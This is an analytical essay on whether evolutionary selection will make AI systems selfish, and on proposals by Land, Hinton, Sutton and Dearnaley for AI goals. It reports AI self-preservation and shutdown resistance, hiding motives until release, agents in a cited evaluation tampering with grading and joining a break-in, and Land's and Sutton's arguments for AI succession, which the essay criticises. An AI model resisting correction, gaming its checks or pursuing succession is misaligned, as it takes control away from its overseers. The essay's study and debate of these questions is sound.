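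Selfish traits evolve reliably when selection is blind, meaning that nobody chooses which variants reproduce. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in a broad sense, which includes breeding, to show that it applies to AI, and then in the narrow, blind sense to predict selfishness. They borrow a framework from Godfrey-Smith in which a process can be more or less Darwinian in several respects:

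| | Most wild animals | AI systems so far |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | random mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | mostly changes that engineers choose |
| Size of changes | mostly small | sometimes complete redesigns |
| Inheritance | from one or two parents | from many systems, including competitors' |
| Control of reproduction | the animals themselves | people, who decide what to copy and release |

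They consider the last row the most important. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

Hendrycks had anticipated this objection and replied that people's choices are a product of competition too, because a developer who selects for safety may lose to one who selects for profit. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition rewards whatever customers, courts and regulators reward. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed poor security at Pan Am, the legal settlements helped to bankrupt the airline.

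They concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has more uses and engineers understand it less well. But breeders didn't need to understand DNA to produce tame dogs.

Breeders have also produced traits that nobody wanted. People who liked flat-faced dogs bred bulldogs that struggle to breathe. People can't deliberately select for or against what they don't check, and with AI they may fail to check a lot. Hendrycks notes that human feedback rewards a system for saying what people *think* is true, which can favour telling them what they want to hear. The comparison with aviation works best for harms that customers can see, such as plane crashes, because a user may never notice a flattering falsehood.

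A system that understands how people select systems might also hide its motives until after its release. Boudry and Friederich reply that it would do this only if it already had selfish motives, so deception can't explain how those motives evolved. They are right, but the motives could come from an accident of training, and deception would then help them persist. Boudry and Friederich leave such cases aside because they are not Darwinian, and admit that this distinction would be "a small consolation" in a catastrophe.

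Nor does "domesticated" mean safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing.

Both sides agree that if AI systems copied themselves without supervision, varied, and competed for money and computing power, selection would favour those best at spreading and resisting shutdown. Domestic animals similarly go feral when people lose control of their breeding. Boudry and Friederich call such selection among AI systems a grave danger, though they suspect that very intelligent systems would plan their own development rather than leave it to blind selection. But planning wouldn't end competition, because if many systems made their own plans, those that planned to multiply would soon outnumber the rest.

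### Self-preservation without evolved drives

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, dismisses the fear that AI systems will want to dominate us. A living thing has to keep feeding and repairing itself or it dies, so selection gave animals drives such as thirst. A language model doesn't maintain itself. If the power fails, it stops until the data centre's staff restart it. People keep the models that serve them well, and Heylighen thinks this makes the models submissive. He worries more about flattery, because chatbots have encouraged delusions and even suicide in some users.

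Heylighen is right that language models have nothing like thirst, but an AI system could try to stay switched on for a different reason. An agent that has to book a flight can't do so if someone shuts it down first, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it doesn't value its own existence. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in 2008 that self-preservation is useful for almost any goal, and concluded that AI systems will have "a strong drive toward self-preservation" unless their makers explicitly design them not to.

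Heylighen thinks this argument relies on an impossible machine, one that traces every path to a single fixed goal. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a game of chess can be played in about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> ways, and the real world is far more complicated. A language model avoids the problem by choosing plausible next steps, and it learns what is plausible from human writing, which is full of human values. He is confident that a model planning a paperclip factory would never suggest using people as raw material.

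But a chess program can't examine every sequence of moves either, and it still protects its queen. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules and no built-in drive to protect its queen, and learned by playing against itself that keeping the queen usually helps. An AI agent could similarly learn that staying switched on usually helps.

Human writing also contains both good and bad examples for AI systems to learn from. The training texts surely include crime novels and many stories about characters who will do anything to survive, though Heylighen considers it highly unlikely that they contain plans for murder.

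There is some evidence that models can reason about their own future without evolved drives. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, a blog post on AI agents, reports that models sometimes consider how their behaviour will affect later versions of the model when deciding how to act, and sometimes describe those versions as their future selves.

A model could reason this way to protect goals that its developers want, so such reasoning is not evidence of selfishness. But it could also preserve bad goals. It also weakens the comparison with dogs, because dogs don't choose their behavior to influence the temperament of their descendants.

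### Helpfulness as insurance

Selection might even favour systems that give up some of their resources to help people. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models this mathematically by comparing lineages of AI systems. A lineage consists of many running copies, or instances, of the same technology. An "aligned" instance uses some of its resources to help people, while a "self-directed" one uses all of them to copy itself.

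Human prosperity alone doesn't make selection favor AI systems that help people, because a richer humanity can support every lineage, including those that never helped. The helpers would be worse off than rivals that shared the benefit without helping. Lo and Zhao get around this problem by noting that instances with the same software and hardware can all fail together. If people then restore mainly the instances that helped them, helping works like insurance against such failures.

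Suppose that a shared failure happens every second year and destroys every instance that people don't restore. In a good year each self-directed instance becomes four, while an aligned one only maintains itself. In a failure year people restore all the aligned instances and none of the others. The lineage then grows as follows:

| Share of instances that are aligned | Good year | Failure year | Both years together |
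|---|---|---|---|
| None | × 4 | × 0 | extinct |
| One third | × 3 | × 0.33 | × 1 |
| Two thirds | × 2 | × 0.67 | × 1.33 |
| All | × 1 | × 1 | × 1 |

A lineage passes on only the probability that an instance will be aligned, so the mixture of aligned and unaligned instances reappears after each failure. With these numbers, the best share is two thirds, and the lineage grows by a third every two years, although no instance in it needs to care about people.

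The advantage depends on people recognising which instances helped them. If they also restore 40 percent of the self-directed instances by mistake, the best share falls to one third. If they restore more than about 57 percent, selection favours no alignment at all.

Lo and Zhao identify several ways in which the arrangement could break down:

- AI systems may learn to restore themselves.
- AI systems may become so numerous that human help is spread too thin to matter.
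- People may stop checking which systems helped, because checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefit.
- Selection may favour some alignment, but less than people need to survive.

Penalties are not a simple solution, because weak ones change nothing and overly strong ones may make it better for a system to fake compliance or escape control than to comply. Lo and Zhao cite an evaluation that OpenAI ran in 2026 with about 1,200 AI agents. Much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system, and about 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation shows agents gaming a test, but it doesn't show selection over many generations.

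The model shows that helpfulness can spread through self-interest alone, but not that it will, because nobody knows how often shared failures will destroy whole lineages or whether people will restore the systems that helped them. A company whose servers fail will probably restore whatever earns it the most money.

In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Ao and Wu (2026) examine Hendrycks's claim that constrained systems lose to unconstrained ones. In their model, people meet in pairs, and AI agents act for them. A "moral AI" can only cooperate, while an unconstrained one can also cheat. Some people are selfish, and others, the conditional cooperators, want to cooperate if the other side will. Each person can see which kind of AI the other has chosen, so choosing a moral AI is a binding promise to cooperate.

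Suppose that when two people meet, two cooperators earn 3 each, two cheats earn 1 each, and a cheat who meets a cooperator earns 5 while the cooperator earns nothing. Suppose also that 40 percent of the population are conditional cooperators, who value mutual cooperation at 6, twice what it earns them. Without moral AI, there are too few of them to trust each other, so everyone cheats and earns 1. When moral AI is available, 28 percent of the population adopts it, and average earnings rise to about 1.3 for conditional cooperators and 2.1 for selfish people.

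Everyone gains on average, but selfish people gain more because they can exploit users whose AI can't cheat back. If people who earn more become more common, the conditional cooperators shrink to about 17 percent, and nobody wants a moral AI any more. The result can be better if people can refuse to deal with anyone who has an unconstrained AI, since everyone may then choose a moral one.

In this model, human preferences evolve rather than the AI systems' goals. If those preferences change only over human generations, the effect could take centuries, and by then the AI systems will have changed beyond recognition.

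### Selfish agents and deadly programs

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, tested selfishness in a simulated band of hunter-gatherers. A language model, GPT-5-mini, played each member. The agents could gather plants, hunt, share food, talk, rob, fight and have offspring. Each run began with eight agents, two of each moral type. Universal agents cared about everyone, reciprocal agents about those who shared their concern for others, kin-focused agents about their family, and selfish agents only about themselves. The researchers then counted the runs in which each type still had living members after 80 steps:

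| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food, visible moral types | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden moral types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

Selfish agents died out in 16 of the 20 runs. When food was scarce, some attacked each other because each reasoned that another selfish agent would never help it and was a dangerous rival. Such killings were rare, so they explain only part of the result. Selfish agents also missed the benefits of hunting together and sharing food.

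The experiment gives little reassurance about AI systems. The prompts told each agent its moral type, and offspring always inherited their parent's type, so the runs can't show whether selfishness would arise by itself. The rules also put selfish agents at a disadvantage. Newborns usually needed food from a parent to survive, and the researchers defined selfish agents as parents who gave none. Such an animal would not be selfish in Dawkins's sense, because it would let its own genes die out. The kin-focused agents are closer to Dawkins's meaning, and they survived most often when food was plentiful.

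The agents were also roughly equal in power and depended on each other, which is when cooperation works best. Hendrycks is concerned about AI systems that no longer depend on humans.

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used language models to evolve programs for Core War, a game from 1984. Two or more programs, called warriors, run in the same computer memory, where each can overwrite the others' instructions. A warrior wins by making its opponents crash and being the last one running. The researchers trained each new warrior against all the earlier ones. Later warriors generally coped with a wider range of opponents, and separate runs produced warriors that behaved similarly.

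The runs had the same rules, which made crashing opponents the measure of success, so this similarity doesn't show that evolution naturally leads to killers. A myxoma virus that kills its host too soon leaves fewer descendants, whereas a warrior loses nothing by destroying its opponents. The study shows how effectively selection can improve killing when the designers reward it, but not what selection would favour among programs that people keep because they translate letters or find tumours.

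### Evolution as an analogy for training

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a different argument from evolution in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare training an AI system to the way selection shaped humans. Selection favoured whatever spread our ancestors' genes, but we enjoy artificial sweeteners and use contraception. Similarly, they argue, a developer who trains a system to be helpful can't predict what it will want once it has new options. This argument doesn't require AI systems to compete or reproduce.

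The online essay *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* illustrates the gap with a hypothetical offer to kill you now and use your atoms to build a being that spreads your genes as effectively as possible. If you valued the spread of your genes above everything else, you would accept at once.

A blog post, *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, replies that human intelligence has been a great success by evolution's standard, which is how many copies of the genes exist. Humans outnumber a typical great ape species by more than ten thousand to one. By that standard, it hardly matters that people think about love or pleasure instead of genes, or that some use condoms. The post argues that if AI turned out as well for us as human intelligence did for human genes, the result would exceed our most optimistic hopes.

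Commenters objected that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whether or not they make the species more numerous. One commenter described a gene that helps its carriers a little but harms the whole species. Suppose carriers always leave 10 percent more offspring than non-carriers, but the gene's spread reduces every animal's offspring, by 20 percent once all animals carry it. The gene still spreads until every animal has it. If the population was stable before, each animal now leaves 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 times as many offspring as before, and the species shrinks by 12 percent a generation.

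The commenters are right about how selection works, and people don't do all they can to spread their own genes. But whatever the definition, the post is right that human genes have become extremely numerous despite the mismatch between human desires and gene-copying.

That is only one case, though, and it may not last. Two thirds of people now live in countries where women have too few children to keep the population stable in the long run. An AI system might likewise serve people well for years while its options were limited, and stop when it gained better ones. The post also concedes that we couldn't be here if intelligence had wiped out our ancestors. It argues that we would then expect to find the ruins of other intelligent species, but that assumes such species arose often enough to leave some.

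Other critics say that the analogy misdescribes what selection trained us to want. Selection favoured particular desires, such as the desire to have sex, have children and protect them, rather than the single goal of spreading our genes. Most people still have those desires. On this view, a system that developers train to be helpful may well stay helpful. Developers can also examine a system's behaviour, change the training data and try again, whereas selection could not correct a person who learned the wrong lesson.

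For this reason, *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient*, another blog post, compares training to dog breeding instead. Dogs adapted to the conditions people created for them and did not acquire an abstract aim to have as many puppies as possible. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has also called breeding the better analogy. He thinks that if careful breeders had selected humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, we would probably have both traits, though he expects the method to fail at some level of ability far above ours.

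Breeding is a better comparison than natural selection while people control the training and can see its results. But developers can't test an AI system as directly as a breeder can test a dog's temper by watching it with children. They can't safely give the system a real chance to seize power to see whether it would, so they have to rely on staged tests, which a capable system may recognise as tests.

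## Three proposals for taking an AI's goals from evolution

Developers have to decide what they would like an AI system to want, even if they can't be sure what it will want, and some writers have looked to evolution for the answer. The philosopher Nick Land thinks an AI should try to increase its own intelligence. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton wants AI systems to care for people as mothers care for babies. Roger Dearnaley, who writes online about AI and ethics, thinks AI systems should serve the people who make them.

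### Land on culling and decay

Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. A former student recalls in Prospect that he loathed the language of human rights and human values. He became a leading writer of neoreaction, a movement hostile to democracy and equality. In *Hell-Baked*, a post on his blog Xenosystems, he happily calls himself a Social Darwinist. He concludes that "everything of value has been built in Hell", because selection drew it from "a vast butcher's yard of unbounded carnage".

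He also thinks that any relief from selection undoes some of what selection has built. He calls this an Iron Law and applies it to genes, individuals, societies and cultures. "Malthusian relaxation is the whole of mercy," he writes, meaning that the only mercy living things ever get is a time when their numbers don't press on their resources.

The biology is partly right. A great many animals died young while eyes and brains were evolving. But selection needs only differences in reproduction, as the two strains of bacteria in a flask show. In 1958 the American geneticist James Crow worked out how much opportunity for selection comes from deaths and how much from births. His index is

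I = Im + If/Ps

where Ps is the share of newborns that survive to breed. Im, the part due to deaths, equals (1 − Ps)/Ps. If measures how unequally the survivors reproduce, and equals the variance in their number of offspring divided by the square of the average. If survivors have two children on average, with a variance of 2, If is 2/4 = 0.5. The index then changes with survival as follows:

| Share surviving to breed | Due to deaths | Due to births | Total |
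|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 80% | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In many past societies only about half of all children survived to adulthood, while in rich countries today about 99 percent do. Land is right that this leaves less opportunity for selection, about a quarter as much in the example. But nearly all of the remaining opportunity comes from differences in how many children people have, so a population in which nobody died young could still evolve.

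The index gives only an upper limit, because selection changes a population only if the differences are heritable. Luck alone could produce a variance of 2 in family size, and many deaths are also due to luck. Still, there is evidence that selection continues where few people die young. Researchers who studied women in Framingham, Massachusetts, found that slightly shorter and heavier women had more children. They predicted that later generations would be a little shorter and heavier too, which is hard to see as either progress or decay.

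### Harmful mutations

The study of mutations gives better support to Land's claim about decay. Every baby has several dozen new mutations, and a few of them may be harmful. Selection removes harmful mutations when the people who carry them have fewer children, so if medicine keeps those people alive and well, the mutations become more common.

This can be very slow. Phenylketonuria is an inherited disease that damages the brain unless a child eats a special diet from soon after birth. A child gets it by inheriting two faulty copies of one gene. In European populations about 1 baby in 10,000 has the disease, so about 1 percent of all copies of the gene are faulty. When affected children never grew up to have children, selection lowered that share by about 0.01 of a percentage point in each generation. Suppose new mutations just offset this loss. Once the diet allows affected people to have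 as many children as anyone else, the share rises from 1 percent to 1.01 percent in a generation. It takes about 100 generations, or at least 2,500 years, to reach 2 percent, and 4 babies in 10,000 then need the diet.

Mutations that do only slight harm are a bigger worry, because there are far more of them. Crow himself thought they were accumulating in rich countries, and compared the problem to a bomb with a long fuse. So Land is right that relaxed selection does harm, but he gives no reason to think that culling is the only remedy. People can treat a mutation's effects, as they do with the diet, and over many centuries they may learn to correct the mutation itself.

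His law applies least well to machines. Genes decay without selection because living things copy them imperfectly, but a computer can compare each copy of an AI model with the original and correct every difference, so even a million copies can be free of errors.

Even if the law held everywhere, it would not follow that we should welcome the culling. Anatomists once learned from the bodies of hanged criminals, but that doesn't justify hanging more people for the sake of medicine. Land also relies on ordinary value judgements when he counts health, beauty and intelligence among the good things that selection made, and people who value those usually care about the suffering and death of the culled as well. He denies that we can judge our Darwinian inheritance from outside it, but we can object to it from within.

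### An AI that wants only to think

Land's advice about AI comes from other posts, in which he attacks the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. A brilliant machine, for example, might care only about making paperclips. Land replies, "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." He means that whatever animals want for its own sake began as a means to survival or reproduction, and then grew.

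Land infers that the only real purposes are the ones Omohundro listed as useful for almost any goal, such as staying in existence and gaining resources. He thinks intelligence is the greatest of them. He argues that a mind that keeps improving its own thinking will outcompete one that holds back for the sake of human beings, so he expects advanced AI to discard our values, and he doesn't regret it.

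The history of our desires doesn't support this conclusion. A man who sits up with his sick sister wants her to get well, and his desire is just as real even though such desires began as a means of spreading genes. If final values grow out of useful ones, we should expect many final values, including friendship and curiosity, not just intelligence.

Selection also has no general tendency to favor intelligence, and most living things have never had a brain. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, so it has to help a good deal with survival and reproduction to be worth keeping. A young sea squirt uses its simple brain to find a place to settle, then breaks down much of that brain once it has fixed itself to a rock.

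Land's best argument is in *Will-to-Think*, where he adapts a thought experiment about Gandhi. In the original, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses, because he doesn't want people to die. In Land's version, the pill would make Gandhi far more intelligent but might change his values in ways he can't foresee. Land asks whether there is "anything we trust above intelligence" as a guide to doing right, and thinks anyone who answers yes contradicts himself.

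This argument has some merit. People who refuse to examine their values may keep bad ones, and a person who thinks harder about slavery or cruelty may be glad to have changed his mind. But a pill could also change someone's values without making him think. If Gandhi came to accept a killing because he learned that it would save a million lives, he could explain his reason to his earlier self. He would have no such reason if the pill had simply dulled his sympathy. Gandhi also has more than two options. He could find out how the pill works or look for a safer one, and that would take thought too.

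The value premise here is that more intelligence is better, whatever its owner does with it. Without the biology, this premise has little appeal, because a clever torturer is worse than a stupid one. When comparing those who accept the pill with those who don't, Land sometimes falls back on asking "Who's going to win?" Von Flussen, the zoologist at German headquarters, asked much the same question about nations.

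### Moloch and the gardener

Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, agrees with Land that competition could eliminate human values, but he wants to prevent that loss. He uses "Moloch", the name of a god to whom people sacrificed children, for competition that forces everyone to give up something they value.

One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but its waste costs every farm $1 a month, so none of them earns anything. A filter that removes the waste costs $300 a month, and if every farm uses one, each earns $700. But a farmer who switches his filter off saves $300 and loses only $1 to his own pollution, so he earns $999 while the others earn $699. Every other farmer has the same incentive, and if they all switch their filters off, they will again earn nothing.

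Alexander thinks that competition has not yet destroyed everything we care about because several things limit it. Resources are sometimes plentiful enough that people don't have to compete for them. There are also physical limits, since slaves who are made to work without rest soon die. And people can coordinate, for instance by passing a law that requires pollution filters. He fears that technology will weaken these limits. Machines don't need rest, and if they can do everything that people do, nobody will lose money by leaving out art, love or even consciousness.

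His remedy is a superintelligent AI that rules the universe for the sake of human values. He writes that "the opposite of a trap is a garden," and he wants the AI to be the gardener. This extends Huxley's garden to the whole universe, but it leaves open whose good the gardener would serve.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written a series of essays on control and AI, points out how much power this remedy requires. Alexander admits that central control can produce a ruler like Stalin, but concludes that the gardener is the only way. People who trust competition more can reasonably reply that animals with brains have competed for half a billion years and plenty of them still seem to have lives worth living, while a single ruler who went wrong would have no rivals to replace it.

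Alexander disagrees with those critics mainly about what will happen, but with Land about what would be good. He and Land could both expect a universe full of efficient machines that feel nothing, and Alexander would still call it a catastrophe.

Carlsmith asks whether people who side with the strong would still do so if the strong put people in prison camps, or if the winner were a blight of tiny self-copying machines that ate their mothers. He sums up the mistake as "might made it is, therefore it was ought". Some admirers of strength reply that the Nazis lost, so strength was not on their side. Carlsmith thinks this reply confuses the claim that strength tends to go with goodness, which he believes is true in some ways, with the claim that whatever is strong is good.

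### Accelerationists and successors

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is an online movement that wants AI to develop as fast as possible. Carlsmith thinks very few people with such views would accept all of Land's views. Many of them just believe that technology and growth do more good than harm, and evidence could show whether they are right.

The movement's founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who writes as Beff Jezos, goes further and describes life as a kind of fire that seeks out energy and turns it into heat. This increases entropy, which is roughly a measure of how far energy has spread out and become useless. He argues that "the universe wants to produce more entropy" and so favours the growth of life, because living things produce it better than rocks do.

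This has strange results as a guide to conduct. A forest fire releases energy in a few days that took the trees decades to store, but hardly anyone prefers the fire to the forest. Carlsmith adds that people who want to be on the winning side should work towards empty space, since physics eventually leads there. He also points out that this will happen without our help. Mill had earlier made a similar point about the advice to follow nature.

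Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on how machines learn by trial and error, has a more moderate view. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued for the succession of humans by AI in four steps:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity and can enforce a shared decision about AI.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
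4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power.

He concluded that succession is inevitable. He also thought we could choose to see AI systems as our offspring and take pride in them, because the universe would be passing from things that copy themselves to things that minds design.

The fourth step is doubtful, since the most intelligent people are often not the most powerful. Sutton could reply that differences in intelligence between people are small compared with the coming difference between people and AI. But even if all four steps are right, they show only that succession is likely, not that it would be good. Sutton's case that it would be good rests on comparing AIs to children, and the comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion. Parents hope that their children will be kind as well as able, and few would be proud of a child who took their home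 from them.

Elon Musk has voiced a gloomier version of the same idea. In 2014 he hoped that humanity was not just the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and in 2025 he said that it increasingly seemed to be. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main program and then has nothing left to do. In Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, published in March 2026, Ginevra Davis takes Musk's comparison to mean that our purpose as a species would be to create such a mind. But a bootloader has its purpose only because a programmer wrote it to start something else. Nobody designed humanity, so the comparison doesn't show that we have a purpose of that kind.

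Davis also thinks people probably can't do anything to make sure superintelligence goes well for them, because by definition they can't foresee what it will do. That doesn't follow. A beginner can't foresee a chess program's moves but can be quite sure that its goal is to win. A superintelligence's goal would matter just as much, and its makers may be able to influence that goal.

### Hinton's mothers

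Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for early work on neural networks, wants to make AI systems care about us. He proposed this in a speech in Las Vegas in August 2025, which Shibu (2025) reported the next day in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Says Artificial Intelligence Needs Programming With ‘Maternal Instincts’*. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts to protect humanity*, he thinks that trying to keep machines permanently subservient will fail once they are cleverer than we are. He expects them to seek more control, whatever their other goals are.

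Hinton therefore looked for a case in which a less intelligent being guides a more intelligent one, and found it in a baby and its mother. Contemporary Quotations' *Hinton and AI* quotes his conclusion about AI: "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me."

Maternal care evolved in mammals because newborns die without milk, so mothers who fed their young left more descendants. But selection limits this care, as the biologist Robert Trivers showed in 1974. Suppose another month of milk would raise an infant's chance of survival by 5 percentage points, but would reduce its mother's future offspring by 0.08 on average. She is equally related to all her young, so selection favours weaning the infant now. The infant is twice as closely related to itself as to a full sibling, so for its genes the loss counts only half as much, or 0.04. That is less than the gain of 0.05, so selection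 favours an infant that keeps begging.

Mothers can also abandon an infant. Giant pandas often have twins, but in the wild they usually raise one and let the other die. In eighteenth-century Paris, parents left thousands of babies a year at the foundling hospital, often because they were too poor to keep them. So a machine that copied maternal behaviour exactly would care for us only while the benefit to it outweighed the burden.

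Hinton presumably wants the affection without the conditions, and a machine could in principle have it. Shared genes explain why maternal love evolved, but love doesn't require them. People love adopted children, and some love their dogs. Developers could leave out hormones and childbirth, but they would need to train a system to care about human welfare for its own sake, and Hinton admits that he doesn't know how to do that.

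Maternal instincts show what could go wrong. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick several times its own size because the chick's begging call sounds like a whole brood of hungry warblers. The warbler responds to signs of need, which the cuckoo can also produce. An AI trained on signs of human contentment might learn to produce those signs without making people content. Chatbots that flatter people may already be doing something like this.

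Mothers also protect their own young against everyone else's. If an AI system had anything like offspring, they would more naturally be copies of itself than people. Evidence from 2026 that some models consider how their behaviour will affect later versions of themselves gives this comparison some substance. A developer who gave an AI a fierce protective instinct would have to be very sure whom the AI would protect.

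A baby's control over its mother is limited. It can get her out of bed at night, but it can't stop her from taking away the scissors or moving to another country. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who spoke at the same conference, disagreed with Hinton's proposal and said that AI should preserve human dignity and agency. Her point is a strong objection to keeping people as babies for ever. Human mothers usually want their children to grow up, and a good guardian for humanity would have to let people make many of their own decisions, including some bad ones.

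Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, saw Hinton's proposal as a simpler version of his own. LeCun wants developers to build systems that can only pursue the objectives people give them, within fixed limits that include empathy and submission to humans. That would leave people in charge, but it relies on the obedience that Hinton expects to fail. Hinton replies that a caring system would not want to lose its care, because it would not want us to die, which is the same reasoning as Gandhi's original refusal. The argument is sound for a system that already cares about the right things, but a system that cared about the wrong things would resist correction for the same reason. Competition could also work against motherly systems, if Hendrycks is right about which systems will spread.

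The value premise in Hinton's proposal is that the strong should look after the weak, and it doesn't depend on the biology. Fathers, nurses and strangers who pull children out of rivers act on it too. The biology adds only an example of a more intelligent creature putting a less intelligent one first. It doesn't show that an AI must either act as our parent or replace us. Another possible model is a good doctor, who knows more than her patients and is devoted to their health but still asks for their consent.

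### Dearnaley's evolved and constructed agents

In *2.5. Evolution and Ethics*, part of a series of blog posts, Dearnaley asks how goals arose in a world that had none. Psychology involves goals but chemistry does not, so he looks for their origin in biology. Natural selection produced organisms that behave as if they want to survive and reproduce. In social animals it also produced a sense of fairness, so an individual who cheats risks angering the others.

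He then divides agents into evolved and constructed ones. He expects evolved agents to care about themselves and their relatives. A constructed agent has no evolutionary history, and he thinks it inherits its purpose from its makers, as other tools do. If its makers are competent, it will have "creator-interest" instead of self-interest, and will protect itself only so that it can keep helping them. He concludes that such a machine would not want moral rights and that we should not grant it any.

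Dearnaley accepts that people could build an AI with almost any goal, just as they could build an aeroplane that dives into a city halfway through its flight. He expects that avoiding the equivalent in AI will take a lot of work, and probably some luck.

The distinction helps counter the idea that every intelligent being must be selfish, but it is less sharp than he suggests. Language models learn from the writing of evolved creatures and can pick up our self-interest from it. And if AI systems copied themselves and competed without supervision, they would become evolved agents too, even if people built the first ones.

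He also says in one place that a constructed agent's goals should copy its makers' goals and the ethics of their society, and in another that its purpose is to maximise its makers' evolutionary fitness. These descriptions conflict. If someone asked for help obtaining contraceptives, an AI built on the first description would help, while one built on the second might withhold the pharmacy's address. People clearly want the first kind, and it makes no use of fitness. At most, evolutionary psychology can help a machine guess what people are likely to want before they tell it.

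Unlike most writers who start from evolution, Dearnaley admits that he has not explained why anyone is obliged to do anything. He sets aside the "ought" that carries moral authority and keeps the engineer's "ought", as in "we ought to use this beam, or the bridge will fall down". In the same sense, the failed poisoner ought to have used more poison. But his summary calls a special role for evolved beings in ethics "not just entirely justified, but inevitable". Engineering can't justify that role or settle whether we should deny moral rights to a machine.

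That requires him to assume that a being which doesn't want moral consideration shouldn't have it. If scientists assembled a human embryo gene by gene and designed the child to want only to serve them, she would be a constructed agent with perfect creator-interest. If she could feel pain, most of us would think it wrong to hurt her, whether or not she asked us to stop. Her case suggests that moral consideration depends on whether a being can suffer or have a life that goes well for it, not on how it came to exist. Nobody yet knows how to tell whether an AI system meets that condition.

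The other premise is that a machine should serve its makers. This is dangerous if the makers are not decent. Bernhardi, for example, would have welcomed a machine that wanted only what the German army wanted. A better premise is that powerful machines should do good, or at least no harm, to everyone they affect. Dearnaley partly allows for this by including the ethics of the makers' society, but a society can also be wrong. What a laboratory builds can hurt people outside it, which gives them a claim on the makers regardless of who evolved and who was constructed.
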